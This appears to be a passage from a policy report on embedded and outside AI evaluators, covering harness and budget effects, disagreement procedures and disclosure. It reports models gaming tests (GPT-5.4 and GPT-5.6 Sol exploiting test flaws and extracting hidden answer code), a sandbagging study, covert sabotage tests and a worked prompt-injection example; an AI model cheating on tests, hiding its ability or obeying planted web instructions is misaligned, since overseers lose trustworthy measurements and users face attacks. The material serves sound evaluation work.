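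Rotating the evaluators should help, though Gujarat's rotation rule didn't stop false reports. As a more direct check, colleagues who have never worked on site could judge the same evidence separately. If the embedded team's conclusions become steadily more lenient than theirs, the outside organization has reason to replace the team. Evaluators can also write down their assessment before they hear the developer's explanation, which makes it easier to see later how much they changed their minds and why.

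Charnock and colleagues suggest a contractual cooling-off period to protect trade secrets. Banning an evaluator's staff from joining the host company for a year or two after an assessment would also make them less tempted to please a future employer. The ban might deter some good candidates, so the evaluator may have to pay more to fill the posts.

### What the agreement should contain

Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators begin by examining whether the company's monitors catch harmful behaviour by its own agents, whether those agents can get around the limits on what they may do, and whether models remain aligned throughout training and use. All three are difficult to judge from outside. Work on the first already began in the 2026 trials.

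Evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. If they ask for more, the developer should provide it unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and it should tell them that reason. This would serve Apollo better than a list of approved staff and materials, because the developer would have to justify each refusal. The developer could still protect its most sensitive secrets.

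The GovAI paper recommends continuous assessment because AI systems and safeguards change so quickly. An evaluator who leaves after four months can't check whether the company made the fixes it promised, as METR and Redwood found after their summer trial. A developer that isn't ready for a permanent team should at least schedule regular visits and agree to an extra one after a serious incident. It should settle the legal terms in advance so that negotiations don't take up the first few weeks after an incident.

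Charnock and colleagues want detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer would see each report first and could redact sensitive information within narrow limits. The evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether the redactions affected its conclusions. METR's November reports come close to the proposed level of disclosure, but Anthropic's right to redact is much broader than the proposal allows.

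A quarterly report is too slow for an urgent danger, so evaluators also need someone to call. A senior employee responsible for safety should be formally accountable for responding to the findings. Serious or unresolved problems should go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The developer should also publish which recommendations it will adopt and when. Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators eventually to take the most serious unresolved problems to a government body, which could act even if the company did not want to.

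## Checking the results, whoever produced them

An embedded evaluator and an in-house team can test the same model and report different results even if neither has made a mistake. A score depends on the model and on many choices about how to run the test, and two teams rarely make all the same choices. A developer has to find out what caused the difference before deciding which team to believe.

### How the harness changes the score

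*SWE-bench Pro* tests whether models can repair faults in software. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on it in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's harness, Claude Code. In its May 2026 guidance for outside evaluators, OpenAI similarly says that GPT-5.5 does better on the company's cyber ranges if the harness uses compaction, which preserves the important parts of earlier work during a long attack, so a team whose harness lacks compaction will underestimate the model.

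Some reported harness effects may be chance, because most studies ran each combination of model and harness only once. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models through three harnesses and reran them with nothing changed. No harness was consistently best. On the 45 hardest software tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same share as an unchanged rerun.

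But there were large exceptions. With one model, a harness called OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two. The lower scores were associated with answers that hit a length limit, because OpenCode does not continue such answers. With another model, OpenCode scored 14 points above one of the other harnesses. Results from other studies are also mixed. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found that three models kept the same ranking in three harness settings, while *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the harness can reverse a ranking. A team therefore has to test the particular model in both harnesses instead of adjusting its score by a standard number of points. It also has to repeat the test in each harness to see how much the score varies by chance.

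Two evaluations can also produce the same total from different results. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that a harness can change which tasks a model solves without improving its overall score. Two teams could both report that 40% of attacks succeed but be counting different attacks, which matters a great deal to the engineers who have to defend against them.

Most of this evidence comes from coding and similar work. The harness probably matters more when a model uses tools over many steps than when it only answers questions.

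### How the computing budget changes the score

The UK AI Security Institute measured how the token budget affected performance on two cyber ranges, one with 32 steps and one with seven. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. This improvement took more money but no special skill from whoever ran the test.

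Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each tenfold increase added about the same amount. Doubling the budget would add about 30% of that (log₁₀ 2 = 0.30). A tenfold difference in budget could easily explain why two teams disagree, though they may hardly notice a twofold difference.

A fixed token budget affects the longest tasks most. The Decoder reports that the institute found an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour and billions on one that takes a week. A limit of 100 million tokens would therefore stop most agents partway through a week-long task, however capable they were. Extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, such as by testing an exploit. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, all the models stopped improving within the standard budget.

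Evaluators sometimes have good reason to set a low token limit. The UK AI Security Institute sets a limit of 2.5 million tokens when it estimates how long a cyber task models can complete. It acknowledges that this understates their ability, but without the limit, recent models succeed too often for it to calculate an estimate. The estimates are useful for comparing models but are poor evidence of what an attacker with a large budget could do. If a score is still rising with budget, OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe it as a lower bound.

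### When a success or failure isn't what it seems

Two teams with the same harness and budget can still count the same runs differently. A refusal looks like inability unless refusals are recorded separately. A task may be impossible because a file is missing, or the scoring may require a detail that the instructions left out.

Even a genuine failure can be misleading. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system. The UK AI Security Institute found that the model had got stuck in the range's ordinary office network, so the result gave little evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

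Successes need checking as well. In early runs, Liu and Han let their agents use the web, and in 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agents fetched the published fix from GitHub. The researchers discarded those runs and cut off the agents' internet access.

METR's time-horizon estimates show how much such decisions can matter. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this person is someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor. GPT-5.4 at first appeared to have a time horizon of about 13 hours. People then reviewed its successes, found that some exploited flaws in the tests, and cut the estimate to about 6 hours.

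GPT-5.6 Sol was harder to measure. METR (2026) detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
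| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

All three have problems. A model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure could understate its ability. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. Counting the attempts as successes rewards the model for something the test wasn't meant to measure. METR considers none of the figures robust. It judged that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

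A model may also notice that it is being tested and deliberately do badly, which evaluators call sandbagging. Apollo Research looked for this in GPT-5.5 by giving it a reason to fail, namely that high scores might lead its developer to remove the ability or block its release. According to OpenAI, the model still answered almost every question correctly, but 52% of its reasoning records in that condition showed at least moderate signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested. An evaluator who saw only the scores would have been more reassured than one who also read the reasoning.

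### Routine execution still requires judgement

Running a fixed test can take more skill than the common proposal assumes. Whoever runs it may have to decide whether to retry after a tool crashes, whether a refusal counts as a failure, and whether a strange success was cheating. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the decision about cheating changed the estimate more than twentyfold. A contractor could make that decision by leaving a setting at its default, and the developer would receive a precise-looking number with no sign that it depended on a decision.

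The developer can still contract out the work, but the instructions should list these decisions and who makes each one. The contractor can apply clear rules itself, such as retrying once after a crash. It should send suspected cheating to a named person for review and deliver the raw transcripts with the score, so somebody else can count the runs differently later.

### The mistakes each side tends to make

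In-house testers know which prompts and tools suit their model, so they should usually be better at drawing out its abilities. They also have a stake in the result. A team that hopes to find a model safe may stop testing once it gets a low score, but check a high one closely for errors. Neither step is dishonest alone, but together they lower the score. When the developer is advertising an ability such as coding, the pressure is towards a higher score.

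Public data can't show how large this bias is, because different organisations rarely report the same test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiles about 102,000 results, and 98.2% of its model-benchmark pairs have results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences may be due to chance, and the count doesn't show whose scores were right.

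Outside evaluators run out of time more often than in-house teams. The EU Code of Practice suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4. They say that evaluators with three weeks or less can find obvious weaknesses but usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones, build a harness for the model or rerun failed tests. These evaluators are likely to understate what the model can do. They can also raise false alarms, because they can't repeat a surprising result. This assessment draws on current practice and published reports, not on an experiment that gave two teams different amounts of time with the same model.

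With longer access, the developer may change the model during those 20 days, so the evaluator should repeat part of its test on the version the developer intends to release.

Developers can also help outsiders with tuning. OpenAI now advises evaluators on how to get the best performance from its models, and asks those who test capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding harness. This should reduce the number of falsely low scores, but outsiders who use only the developer's harness will miss whatever it fails to bring out. An evaluator should therefore keep some time for its own methods. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, strengthened its jailbreak of GPT-5.5 with a purpose-built harness of its own.

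Evaluators with little time have to choose between testing for more risks and checking each other's results. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the American and British AI safety institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" on OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024. That was a sensible way to cover more risks in a short period, but teams that run different tests have little chance to catch each other's mistakes.

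### What OpenAI and Anthropic found when they tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal alignment and safety tests on the other's public models. Both companies relaxed some of their external filters for the tests and published the results. Each served as an outside evaluator with the skills and computing power of a large in-house team.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 at least as well aligned as its own models overall, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to help with misuse. But Anthropic had built its test harness for Claude. Models had to write requests for tools as ordinary text instead of using OpenAI's own mechanism, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes in about 6% of all transcripts.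 Most often, a model said it would use a tool and then ended its turn without doing so.

In a test of covert sabotage, Anthropic used each company's normal tool mechanism but couldn't preserve the models' hidden reasoning between turns. Claude models succeeded at sabotage much more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of that difference to how well the models could work with Anthropic's harness. An unsuitable harness can therefore make a rival's model look safer by making it harder for the model to use its tools for sabotage.

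OpenAI (2025) found that an automatic grader had distorted the results of one of its jailbreak tests. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly below OpenAI's reasoning models, but after reading many of the transcripts, staff concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap. In one example, a landlord wanted a polite excuse for rejecting disabled tenants. Opus 4 answered with lawful criteria for screening tenants and a reminder to apply them equally to everyone. The grader failed this answer but passed a blunter refusal from Sonnet 4. Such errors affected every model but were more common for the Claude models.

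OpenAI also replayed conversations that human red-teamers had developed against its own models. Claude did well on them, but it may have had other weaknesses that nobody had looked for. Both companies warned readers against precise comparisons.

The exercise was still useful. Bowman and colleagues say it can reveal blind spots, and OpenAI valued the tests of less conventional situations, such as whether a model would report wrongdoing on its own initiative. But exchanges like this take a lot of organising, and Anthropic expected them to remain a small part of its work. It suggested publishing test materials instead, which would take less effort but make them more likely to leak into training data.

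### A procedure for finding the cause of a disagreement

The two companies found many of these problems by reading transcripts after the tests. An in-house team and an outside evaluator can plan for them before testing starts.

They should first agree on the claim, because the right set-up depends on it. OpenAI distinguishes three kinds:

- **What a model can do at its best.** Each team should use the strongest harness and budget that a capable user could plausibly have.
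- **How two models compare.** The tasks, scoring and budget should be the same for both, and so should the harness or set of harnesses.
- **How well safeguards resist attack.** The testers should have the skills, tools and budget of the attacker they are worried about.

Before anyone sees a result, the teams should write down the claim being tested and how they will handle refusals, crashes and cheating. Otherwise each team can choose the rules that favour its own result.

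Next, both teams run a shared subset of tasks on the same checkpoint, each with its own harness. They draw most of these tasks at random. Each team then reruns its part with nothing changed, to measure chance variation, and regrades the other's transcripts without seeing the original grades. Regrading doesn't require running the model again, and it would have exposed the problem with the landlord question.

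If a gap remains, the in-house and outside teams each run the other's harness. A developer that wants to protect its harness can host it on its own servers. The outside evaluator should keep its other tests private, so that the developer learns only the shared tasks.

### A worked example

In this invented example, an AI agent reads web pages that contain hidden instructions, and a run counts as a failure if the agent obeys them. The in-house team finds 62 failures in 200 runs (31%). The outside team runs the same 200 tasks and finds 90 (45%).

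The gap is 14 percentage points. If the runs are independent, its standard error is √(0.31 × 0.69/200 + 0.45 × 0.55/200), or about 4.8 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 5 to 23 points. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but its size remains uncertain.

Because both teams used the same tasks, they can also compare results task by task. Suppose both teams recorded failures on 42 tasks, only the in-house team on 20, and only the outside team on 48. This paired comparison narrows the interval slightly, to about 6 to 22 points. It also identifies the 68 tasks on which the teams' results differed, whose transcripts are the ones for staff to read first.

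The unchanged reruns give 66 failures for the in-house team and 87 for the outsiders, so neither rate moves by more than two points. Regrading changes only a few results. The teams then swap set-ups:

| | In-house set-up | Outsider's set-up | Effect of set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house staff | 62 (31%) | 82 (41%) | 10 points |
| Outside staff | 68 (34%) | 90 (45%) | 11 points |
| Effect of team | 3 points | 4 points | |

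Changing the set-up adds 10.5 points on average and changing the team adds 3.5, so the set-up accounts for about three-quarters of the 14-point gap. The interval for the set-up effect is about 4 to 17 points. For the team effect it is about −3 to 10, so there may be no difference between the teams.

If the gap had followed the people instead, the in-house staff would still have found about 62 failures with the outsider's set-up. The teams would then look at whatever the instructions left open, such as when to restart a stalled run. A third possibility is that each team does well only with its own set-up. The set-up effect would then differ greatly between the two rows, and averaging them would be misleading. The likely cause would be lack of practice with the other team's set-up, so the teams should train each other before trying again.

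Once the teams know that the set-up caused the difference, they can change one part of it at a time. Suppose they find that the in-house harness shortens long web pages and sometimes cuts off the hidden instructions, so some attacks never reached the agent. The right figure then depends on the claim being made, and averaging the two would be misleading. If the product on sale shortens pages in the same way, 31% is closer to what its users face. If customers can build their own agents with the model, some will give it whole pages, and the developer should plan for 45%.

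The number of runs limits how small a gap this method can detect. With 200 independent runs each, the teams would notice a true gap of 14 points about four times in five. To notice a gap of 5 points as often, they would need roughly 1,500 runs each. Pairing runs on the same tasks reduces the number needed. With 445 shared tasks, Liu and Han could detect differences of about 5 points equally often.

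The full procedure takes 1,200 runs, counting the reruns, which is cheap for short tasks. At $429 each, the median cost of a GPT-6 Astra run on Zero Energy, the runs would cost about $515,000. For tests that expensive, the teams could swap set-ups on perhaps a dozen runs and read every transcript. They wouldn't get a precise estimate of the effect, but they might well find its cause.

### What a report has to disclose

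Readers can rarely check any of this from published results. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results they examined lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the limit on answer length. When a developer and an outsider both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' reports contained none of these details, and the outsiders' contained 17% of them on average. Most of the benchmarks were ordinary public ones, so reports on dangerous abilities may be more complete.

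*Audit Cards* scored 20 reports on frontier systems by how fully they covered each topic, on a scale from 0 to 2. The average scores were lowest for the evaluators' access and resources (0.35) and for how the evaluators were chosen and paid (0.15).

A report should therefore include:

- **The claim.** Readers need to know whether the test estimates the most a model can do, compares models or tests safeguards.
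- **The system.** This means the checkpoint, the tools and the safeguards that were active, and any differences from the released version. Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to the version and uses that the evaluators examined, and require a new review when the model changes.
- **The harness and budget.** The report should give the tokens, time and attempts allowed, and say whether scores were still rising at the limit.
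- **The number of runs.** It should come with an interval and the result of an unchanged rerun. The UK AI Security Institute already publishes run counts, such as 15 runs at up to 10 million tokens and five at up to 100 million for some models.
- **Doubtful runs.** Evaluators should count the refusals, crashes, broken tasks and suspected cheating, and give the score under each reasonable way of treating them, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol.
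- **Limits on the evaluators.** These include the working days they had, the access they lacked and the tests they dropped.
- **Control over the report.** METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol opens by saying that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it. A footnote adds that METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of this review, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information.
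- **Disagreements.** If a second team got a different answer on shared tasks, the report should give both figures and the likely cause.

If a developer must withhold some of this for security, the report should list what is missing. The essentials of the invented test fit into a few sentences. The agent obeyed hidden instructions in 31% of 200 tasks in the developer's set-up and 45% in the evaluator's. Most of the gap came from the developer's harness, which cut off part of some pages. Customers who build their own agents should expect the higher rate.
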